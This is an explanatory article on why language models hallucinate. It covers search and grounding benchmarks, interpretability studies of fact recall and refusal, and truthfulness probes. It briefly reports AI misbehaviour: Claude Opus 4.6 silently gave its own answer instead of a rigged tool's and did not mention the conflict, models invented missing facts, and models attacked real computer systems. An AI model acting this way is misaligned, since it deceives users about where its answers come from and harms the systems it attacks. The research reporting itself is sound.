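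Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested both methods on 101 questions they wrote themselves. With the interleaved method, the database's figure was correct about 58% of the time when it returned one. The smaller Gemma model's own number was correct 5% of the time, and the larger model's was correct 17% of the time. In most of the database's errors, it returned a related statistic instead of the one the question called for.

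The database often returned nothing. The paper reports that 23–24% of database questions got a response, but its counts give 46% for the smaller model (366 figures from 793 questions) and 28% for the larger (114 from 407). By those counts, a database question led to a correct figure 27% of the time with the smaller model and 16% with the larger.

The second method produced far more accurate numbers, again for a minority of questions.

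| | Gemini 1.5 Pro alone | With tables (9B query writer) | With tables (27B query writer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with statistics | 9% | 24% | 29% |
| Statistical claims | 28 | 210 | 190 |
| Accurate | 39% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Wrong claims | ~17 | ~3 | ~2 |

A number counted as accurate if it matched the retrieved table, so one copied correctly from a slightly unsuitable table would still count. Even so, the model gave many more numbers with the tables, and almost none of them were wrong. Most of the remaining errors were in the conclusions. With the smaller query writer, Gemini drew 82 inferences from the figures, and about 23 were wrong or went beyond the data. For example, it inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families.

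Statistics were missing mainly because the database questions were badly written or because Data Commons did not hold the data, especially for places outside the United States. Later projects have mostly worked on improving access. In September 2025 Google released a Data Commons server that AI agents can query through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Soon afterwards Wikimedia Germany launched the Wikidata Embedding Project, which lets software search Wikidata, a database of structured facts related to Wikipedia, by meaning instead of exact keywords. Better access should help with the badly written questions, but it can't supply statistics that the database lacks.

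### HalluHard: real sources, unsupported claims

Most questions can't be answered from an official table, so the model has to rely on documents. HalluHard, a test published by Fan and colleagues in February 2026, measures how well models do this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

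An automated judge extracts the claims from each answer and samples five of them. For each one, it searches the web, opens the full text of likely sources, including PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has made five attempts. It then checks separately whether the cited source is right and whether that source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, imports and functions instead, and a single one makes the whole answer count as a hallucination.

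These rates can't be compared with those from AA-Omniscience, which have a different denominator.

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
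| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Hallucination rates measured without search can overstate how often a model says something false. Without search, the model has to cite from memory, and a true statement with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. Opus 4.5's rate of 84% on claims about research does not necessarily mean that 84% of those claims were false.

Search helped most with research and medicine. In law it helped Opus but not GPT-5.2, and in programming it helped GPT-5.2 but not Opus. Small differences in these results mean little, because the judge is itself a model. On about 120 claims that two people also labelled, the judge agreed with them 97% of the time about whether the source was right, but only 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The second question is also hard for people, who agreed with each other on it 92.5%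 of the time.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also reported the two checks separately. The last column below, derived from their figures, shows how often a claim went beyond its source when the source was right.

| Model | Web search | Wrong or invented source | Claim not supported | Not supported, where the source was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 38.6% | 83.9% | ~74% |
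| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | ~24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | no | 28.1% | 73.8% | ~66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | ~49% |

Search reduced bad references to about 7% for both models. But with GPT-5.2, about half the claims that cited a proper source still contained something the source did not support. Readers who check only that a link leads to a real paper on the right topic therefore learn very little about whether the claim is true.

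Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might find a paper's title and abstract and fill in the rest. They also observed that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which probably explains much of the gap between them. If so, Opus did better partly by choosing sources it could read. That is sensible for a general question, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what a particular experiment found.

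In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates tended to rise from one answer to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later answers. The model receives the whole conversation as input, so its earlier mistakes become part of the text it works from. In programming, the rates tended to fall, probably because those conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

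More reasoning before answering had mixed effects. In law, without search, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% with a medium amount and fell again to 25.7% with the most. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every level. Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

Although the test was large, its evidence on search covers only two companies' models from late 2025, both since replaced. Fan and colleagues did not test open-weight models with search, and they left out Gemini's search because their judge could not open the links it returned. A better PDF reader alone might considerably change the results for research questions.

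### Curated legal libraries

Legal publishers more or less promised better results from AI research tools that search a closed, professional library instead of the open web, and some advertised their tools as free of hallucinated citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the study from which HalluHard takes most of its legal questions. They put more than 200 questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve from the companies' own collections of cases and commentary. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it.

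The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. They did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, so the libraries helped, but far less than the advertising implied. The tools date from 2024 and have no doubt changed. The underlying difficulty is harder to remove, because an overruled case can match a question just as well as the case that replaced it, so a tool can retrieve an authentic document that is the wrong one to rely on.

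Both kinds of mistake appear in court filings. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a Colorado judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each in July 2025 over filings with roughly 30 defective citations, including misquotations and citations to cases that do not exist. AIMultiple, an industry research site, cites a public database by Damien Charlotin that listed 1,598 cases of AI hallucination worldwide by June 2026, with about eight more added each day.

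### Keeping to a document

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced a simpler test, FACTS Grounding, which leaves out the search and gives the model the document directly. It has 1,719 examples, and the best model at launch, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. A year later Google DeepMind (2025) replaced the test with a second version and added tests of parametric knowledge, web search and answering questions about images. The table gives three of the four scores at that launch, from *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

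| Model | From memory | With web search | Keeping to a given document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4 | 58.6% | 75.3% | 54.7% |

From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, recall rose by 13 points and search by 20, but grounding fell by about 5, which is more than the margins of error of about 2 points on each score would explain. OpenAI's o3, fifth overall, scored only 36.2% on grounding. Keeping to a source seems to be a separate skill, and developers can't count on a model with better recall being better at it. One possible reason is that a model that recalls more facts has more to add to what the document contains. These additions may well be true, but they are still errors in a summary of a contract or a patient's record.

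### When the text does not contain the answer

Sometimes the model receives a document that is accurate and relevant but lacks the fact needed to answer the question. Researchers call a text "sufficient context" for a question if it contains everything needed to work out a definite answer. For example, a museum page that lists last year's fee and notes only that prices have since changed is not sufficient context for a question about the current fee.

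In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren and colleagues sorted questions by whether the context given to the model was sufficient to answer them. Large commercial models did well when it was, but when it wasn't they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Smaller open models often failed even with sufficient context. The researchers then combined an estimate of sufficiency with the model's confidence to decide when the model should answer. Among the questions it answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

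Wei and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Before any extra training, retrieved documents gave Llama 3.1 8B a few more right answers but did not reduce its wrong ones. The documents mainly made the model abstain less often, as if relevant text always contained the answer.

Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested a simple remedy in September 2026. The company, which runs a marketplace for AI services, had sixteen models extract a field, such as a price, an author or a publication date, from web pages. It made 42 pairs of pages that differed in a single row. One page of each pair had the requested field, and the other had only a decoy, such as an old price or the name of a fact-checker.

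On the pages without the answer, the models invented one 70.7% of the time. An instruction to leave missing fields empty and not to guess reduced this to 20.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol's invented answers fell from 30 to 6 across 36 pages, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 14 to 1. A company with a commercial interest in the subject ran the test, once per model. The rates cover only pages where the field was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models skip fields that were there. Still, such a large drop from one instruction suggests that many models can detect when an answer is missing but fill the gap anyway unless told not to. GPT-5-mini's behavior changed similarly when it was told how its answers would be scored.

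In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues found that models hallucinated more about little-known artworks and papers than about made-up ones, on which they abstained more often. The questions were short, and the models answered without search. The researchers suggest that the training text contains enough about an obscure item to prompt a guess. If so, a model that searches only when a name is unfamiliar will often fail to search when it needs to.

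### When the source and the model's memory disagree

A model with a search tool still has the knowledge it learned in training, which can conflict with what it finds. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined this in search agents, models that run many searches in a row to answer one difficult question. It used BrowseComp, a test whose questions are meant to require piecing together several web pages. Some agents did surprisingly well without tools, including MiniMax M2.5, which answered 44.5% of the questions from memory.

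The researchers then gave the agents back their search tool but removed every document that supported the answer. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi-K2.6 did worse than they had without tools. MiniMax M2.5 fell to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

This is less clearly a fault. Accuracy falls when an agent is misled into replacing a correct answer with a wrong one, but it also falls when an agent behaves rather well by declining to give an answer it recalled but couldn't confirm. These figures don't distinguish the two cases.

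More worryingly, more than half of the queries in the search records came from the agents' own guesses instead of leads they had found, and the share rose to 70–80% late in a search. When supporting evidence appeared, the four models examined used it only 25–32% of the time. Testing a guess is reasonable if the guess is good, but an agent with a wrong guess may spend the whole search looking for support for it and pass over the page with the answer.

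To test how well agents search when they can't rely on memory, the researchers wrote 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every agent answered fewer than 2% of them. With search, their scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Part of that drop may be because the new facts are harder to find, since the researchers avoided well-known events. But the ranking of the models also changed, so a high score on BrowseComp is weak evidence that an agent can find new information.

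Always trusting the source would not be right either. Suppose a page is right with probability s and the model's memory with probability m, independently of each other. If they disagree and exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the page is

s(1 − m) / [s(1 − m) + m(1 − s)]

If a page is right 95% of the time and the model's memory is right 70% of the time, the page has an 89% chance of being right when the two disagree, so the model should follow it. If the model's memory is right 98% of the time, that chance drops to 28%, and the model should keep its own answer or at least mention the conflict. The right policy therefore depends on calibration and on the kind of fact. A model may be highly confident about who runs a company and be a year out of date, whereas a capital city rarely changes. The quality of the page matters just as much. A Grokipedia page on a subject where Grokipedia's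 content is disputed is much less likely to be right than a census table.

Users can rarely tell whether the model answered from memory or from the page it was given. Either answer can include the same link, and if memory and the page agree, checking the source will not show which one the model used. The text alone does not contain that information, so some researchers look for it in the model's activations.

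## How far a model's recall of facts can be explained

Nobody can yet fully trace how a large model arrives at a name or a date, but researchers have a fairly detailed account of the step in which a model either answers a question or declines it. That step matters because many hallucinations happen when a model answers a question it should have declined.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

The account of how models recall facts comes mainly from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). It studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers tested the model on Michael Batkin, a name it had no information about. When it continued the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a pretrained model would, it guessed "Pickleball". When the researchers asked it in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised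 and said it could find no definitive record of him.

They then traced which features led to the apology. Features related to sports pushed the model toward naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any chat, so declining seems to be the model's default. Features for unfamiliar names also pushed the model toward declining, and they too seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

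When a model is asked about Michael Jordan's sport, his name activates features specific to him. These activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, recognising a name only removes a default refusal, and the model still has to recall the fact separately.

### A familiar name without the fact

If recognition and recall are separate, a model can recognise a name and stop refusing to answer, even though it has no facts to recall. Lindsey and colleagues found an example consistent with this when they asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher in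 their own group, it declined to answer.

None of the "known answer" features identified earlier were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. The researchers then strengthened or suppressed features while the model ran, to test whether the output changed as their explanation predicted.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | "Known answer" features raised | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
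| Jordan's sport | "Known answer" features suppressed | Sometimes replies with a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Unfamiliar name" features raised | No refusal |
| A paper by Batson | "Known answer" features raised | Hallucinates instead of declining |
| A paper by Karpathy | "Known answer" features strongly suppressed | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results support the account. The third doesn't, because more "unfamiliar name" activity should have made the model decline. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity to have much effect, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Changes that large may also put the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

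The account may explain why the models that Fan and colleagues tested hallucinated more about little-known works than about made-up ones. A made-up title should leave the default refusal in place, but a little-known one may be just familiar enough to remove it.

The account explains much less about popular myths and outdated facts, because the model has an answer in those cases and the "known answer" features would presumably be active, as they are for Jordan.

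### The same signal in Gemma and Llama

Four months earlier, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in two other companies' models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

At each step, a model's activation is a list x of a few thousand numbers, and most concepts are spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then converts it back:

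a = f(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = aW₂ + b₂

The function f sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in a)

The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each entry of a is a feature, and the matching row of W₂ is the pattern of activations it stands for. The autoencoder doesn't name the features, so a person or another model has to work out what each one represents by reading texts in which it is active.

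Ferrando and colleagues collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models about them. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. To score how well each feature detected unknown items, they took the share of unknown items on which it was active and subtracted the share of known ones. They reversed the subtraction for features that detect known items. They then looked for features that scored high on all four kinds of item.

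The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the models' middle layers. One "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma model was active for "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while a "known" feature was active for the real versions of all three. The researchers also tested the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these, as expected.

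Steering gave the clearest results in the same 2-billion-parameter model. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model refuse to answer almost every question, and removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Raising the "known" feature only slightly reduced refusals, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. As in the Haiku study, the changes were large, about twice the size of the activation they were added to.

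The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to teach a model which names it has information about, and fine-tuning seems to teach it to use that distinction when declining to answer. This may be why relabelling a few thousand questions with "I don't know" works as well as it does, since the model doesn't have to learn the distinction from scratch.

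Recognition also seems to affect the lookup itself. These models contain attention heads, which copy information from one word's position to another. Early heads gather the parts of a name at its last word, and later heads copy a fact, such as a birthplace, from there to the position where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these later heads attended less to unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even for known names.

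That suggests one possible reason for Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro often fail to recall facts they have encoded. If a rare name activates the "unknown" feature by mistake, the model may not look up a fact it has stored, though neither study tested this.

The model's answers about its own knowledge are only loosely connected to these features. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, it leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones, and increasing the features' activation shifted its reply only a little. They also found a separate "uncertainty" feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones moderately well. This feature was also active in ordinary text, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

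A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ always loses some information, and its features may not include the concept a researcher is looking for. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could turn out to be active on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

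### Attribution graphs

A list of active features doesn't show which features caused the answer. Lindsey and colleagues address this with attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features affect one another and the output for one prompt. They tested the method on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku correctly completed with "Austin".

To build the graph, the researchers first trained a substitute for part of the model. It uses 30 million features to imitate the model's neurons, which are small computing units. For the Dallas prompt, they added correction terms wherever the imitation was inexact and copied the attention patterns from the real model. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the word "Austin", removed the weak connections, and grouped and labelled the remaining features by hand.

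The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was partly reasoning in two steps and partly using a shortcut. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is among the best existing explanations of how a model recalled a fact.

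Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did.

Two of the method's limitations make hallucinations especially hard to explain. A graph shows which features were active, but not why an expected feature was inactive, and hallucinations often involve a "can't answer" signal that failed to appear. In the Karpathy case, the researchers found the missing signal by comparing the prompt with those about Jordan and Batson, which is possible only if someone already suspects what is missing. The graphs also don't explain attention patterns, although Ferrando and colleagues found that the recognition features act partly by changing attention.

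### Descriptions in ordinary language

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the output of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs is itself complex. The company's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model they are studying. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Both copies first learn from Claude's summaries of text. Reinforcement learning then makes descriptions more probable if they lead to better reconstructions.

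The measure of success is

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the description was no more useful than knowing the average activation, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The published tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions were informative in a case where a model's own answer conflicted with a source. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then went back to that number. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from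 the tool's output. A user who saw only the reply would have assumed that 491 came from the tool.

The tool also helped find a fault in the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt written in English, and the descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

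The descriptions also contain hallucinations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions included false claims about the text the model was reading "at a substantial rate", and that this rate stayed about the same throughout training. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

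This is unsurprising because the reward in training depends on the reconstruction, not on whether the description is true. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean chronicle still conveys that the passage is about Korean history. On average, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

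Anyone can check a claim about the input by reading it, but someone studying hallucinations wants to know things the text doesn't show, such as whether the model recognised an author. The best available test is to edit the description of an activation, convert it back into an activation, and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. This worked about half the time when researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of the rhyme a model was planning.

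### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool from 2026, is simpler and produces words instead of sentences. A Jacobian is a table that records how much each number in a later part of the model would change if one number in an earlier layer rose slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in many texts to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix estimates the activation's effect on the output, which researchers can read as a list of words. For the Dallas prompt, a good lens should show "Texas" somewhere in the middle layers, even though the model never writes that word.

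The original lens gives every position equal weight, and some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a modified version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate average for each cluster, and combines the averages using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the result as preliminary.

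A lens can't make up a false sentence, and once someone has calculated its matrix, using it takes little compute. But it is crude, because one fixed matrix per layer can't capture relationships that change with context. It also outputs single words, and no single word means "recognises this author but doesn't know his papers".

### Why two laboratories changed direction

All of these tools produce plausible-sounding explanations, which is a reason for caution. In 2009, neuroscientists showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that the same thing happens with language models. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can yield convincing explanations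 of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternatives. Ferrando and colleagues did some of this by repeating their steering experiments with randomly chosen features.

An explanation can also be accurate without being useful. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests. On requests unlike the training examples, probes that used the autoencoder's features did worse than probes trained on the model's raw activations, which also take less compute. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

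By December the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now chooses a concrete safety problem, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning. It uses more complex tools only when those fail. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan had both worked on the entity-recognition study, so they had seen a sparse autoencoder succeed. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's study of whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet could tell that it was being tested as his first example of influential work.

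Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning may reveal less. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in practice, for instance by attacking real computer systems, and the causes need to be investigated.

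Both announcements are judgments about which work will produce useful results soonest, made by people worried about fast progress in AI. Neither proves that a full explanation is impossible. Still, both teams had strong reasons to want the original plan to succeed. Neither new program appears to focus mainly on ordinary factual errors, so better explanations of hallucinations may come mostly as a by-product of work on misbehavior.

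### The case that networks are already readable

Some researchers think the original goal is more achievable now than it used to be. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, published the most prominent argument for this, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on a model's own neurons.

Models are usually thought to represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so to pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is called superposition. If so, a neuron means little by itself, and researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. The best-known evidence was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped develop the superposition view, now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that both share.

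Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" as training went on, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might take these for unrelated meanings. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and each direction, or "pole", may represent something different. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

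If that is right, it would help with hallucinations, because researchers could study recognition and recall directly in the model, without a substitute network that loses information. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion paper, supports part of the argument. It finds that neurons are active only some of the time, and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they will be active. It also compares neurons with random directions in the activations, which is the kind of control that the dead salmon example shows is needed.

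The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron that responds to the Titanic, but also weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Counting those weak responses gives the neuron more jobs, and he warns against treating the figure as precise.

The 90% figure is also hard to compare with earlier results. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started judged only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's new estimate for GPT-2 XL itself, which Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives as about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes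 from the definition of "interpretable", which Nanda considers too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Other critics doubt that the figure is good evidence of how well researchers understand a whole model. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

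Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A label such as "the Titanic" describes what a neuron responds to, but an explanation of an answer also has to include what the neuron does next, in combination with all the other active neurons. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that this will make a complete picture hard to guarantee, since a neuron for pointed objects might play a different role when a neuron for socks is also active. GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs. Most of those pairs surely don't matter, but the labels can't be used to tell which ones do.

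A good test would be to explain the wrong answer to the Karpathy question using only the model's neurons. If researchers could do that quickly for many such errors, the disagreement over definitions would matter much less.

### From one hallucination to the next

The Karpathy case is good evidence about why Haiku gave that answer, since strongly suppressing the recognition features made it decline to answer. It also suggests that models will invent papers for famous researchers more readily than for unknown ones. Anyone can test this by asking a model questions, without looking inside it.

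It gives no idea of how many hallucinations have the same cause. Suppose researchers examined n hallucinations chosen at random and the account fitted all of them. They could then say with 95% confidence that the share it doesn't fit is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

That limit is 63% with 3 cases, about 10% with 30, and about 1% with 300. If attribution graphs are informative for only a quarter of prompts, getting 300 usable cases would take about 1,200 hallucinations, and the other 900 would remain unexplained. Those 900 might well have different causes from the 300, because the graphs probably work best where the mechanism is simple.

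An explanation of how one model recalls facts may not apply to another. Similar recognition features in Haiku, Gemma and Llama suggest that the mechanism is common, but these are all fairly small models from 2024, and steering had less effect in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one. Researchers would have to find the features again and repeat the tests in each new model.

It is much easier to find one cause of an error than to show that an answer has no errors. Finding one cause can be enough to fix a problem, as it was when Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. But to certify that an answer is not a hallucination, researchers would have to rule out every way the model could have gone wrong, including ways nobody has described. They would need something close to a full explanation, which is no longer the main goal at either laboratory. A hallucination detector can be useful without a full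 explanation, as long as someone measures how often it is right.

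## Detecting false statements from a model's activations

A probe can flag many invented names and dates while the model is still writing. It does much worse on mistakes about familiar subjects and on kinds of error missing from the probe's training examples. Researchers disagree about whether probes detect falsehood or mostly unfamiliarity. In some tests, probes add little to what can be learned from the model's output alone.

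### Building a probe

A researcher usually trains a probe on a few thousand answers labelled true or false. For each answer, h is the list of activations at one layer and one position, often the last word. The probe converts h into an estimated probability that the answer is false:

p = σ(w·h + b)

The term w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ again squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average of

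−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a false answer and 0 for a true one. Since h usually has thousands of entries, most researchers also penalise large weights, so that the probe doesn't simply memorise its examples.

The model's weights stay the same, and the probe takes almost no compute to run. In Llama 3.3 70B, h has 8,192 entries, so the probe adds about 8,000 multiplications per token to the model's own 70 billion or so. The small amount of compute also makes it practical to use probes during training, as Goodfire does.

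### False alarms and misses

A probe scores each claim and flags as false those that score above a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of false claims that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of true claims that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false. AUC summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen false claim scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

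The best probes for long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reached a recall of about 70% at a false positive rate of 10%. The table shows what these rates would mean for 1,000 claims.

| Share of claims that are false | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 210 | 90 | 70 | 75% |
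| 5% | 35 | 15 | 95 | 27% |
| 2% | 14 | 6 | 98 | 12.5% |

In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of false claims,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When 5% of claims are false, nearly three out of four flags are false alarms. The false positive rate would have to fall to 3.7% for half the flags to be correct. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common false claims are. The probe could still be useful for deciding which claims to look up. A search tool would have to check only the 130 flagged claims out of 1,000, and 1.7% of the unflagged claims would be false.

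### The claim that models know more than they say

Researchers in this area hope that a model represents the truth internally even when its output is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. Their method needed no labels and, across six models and ten sets of questions, was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It stayed accurate when the prompt pushed a model toward wrong answers.

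In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from true and false statements about six topics, including cities and animals. Orgad and colleagues found in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that the signal of truthfulness is concentrated at particular words, such as those that contain the answer. They also found that detectors trained on one set of questions did not work well on others, a problem that has persisted.

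### Flagging invented details in long answers

Most early probes classified single statements or short answers. Obeso and colleagues wanted to flag errors within long answers that mix true and false details. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 requests for detailed factual answers, and wrote roughly ten times as many new ones. The larger set, LongFact++, covers specialised topics, famous people, landmark court cases and scholarly references. Answers on these subjects tend to contain many names, dates and citations.

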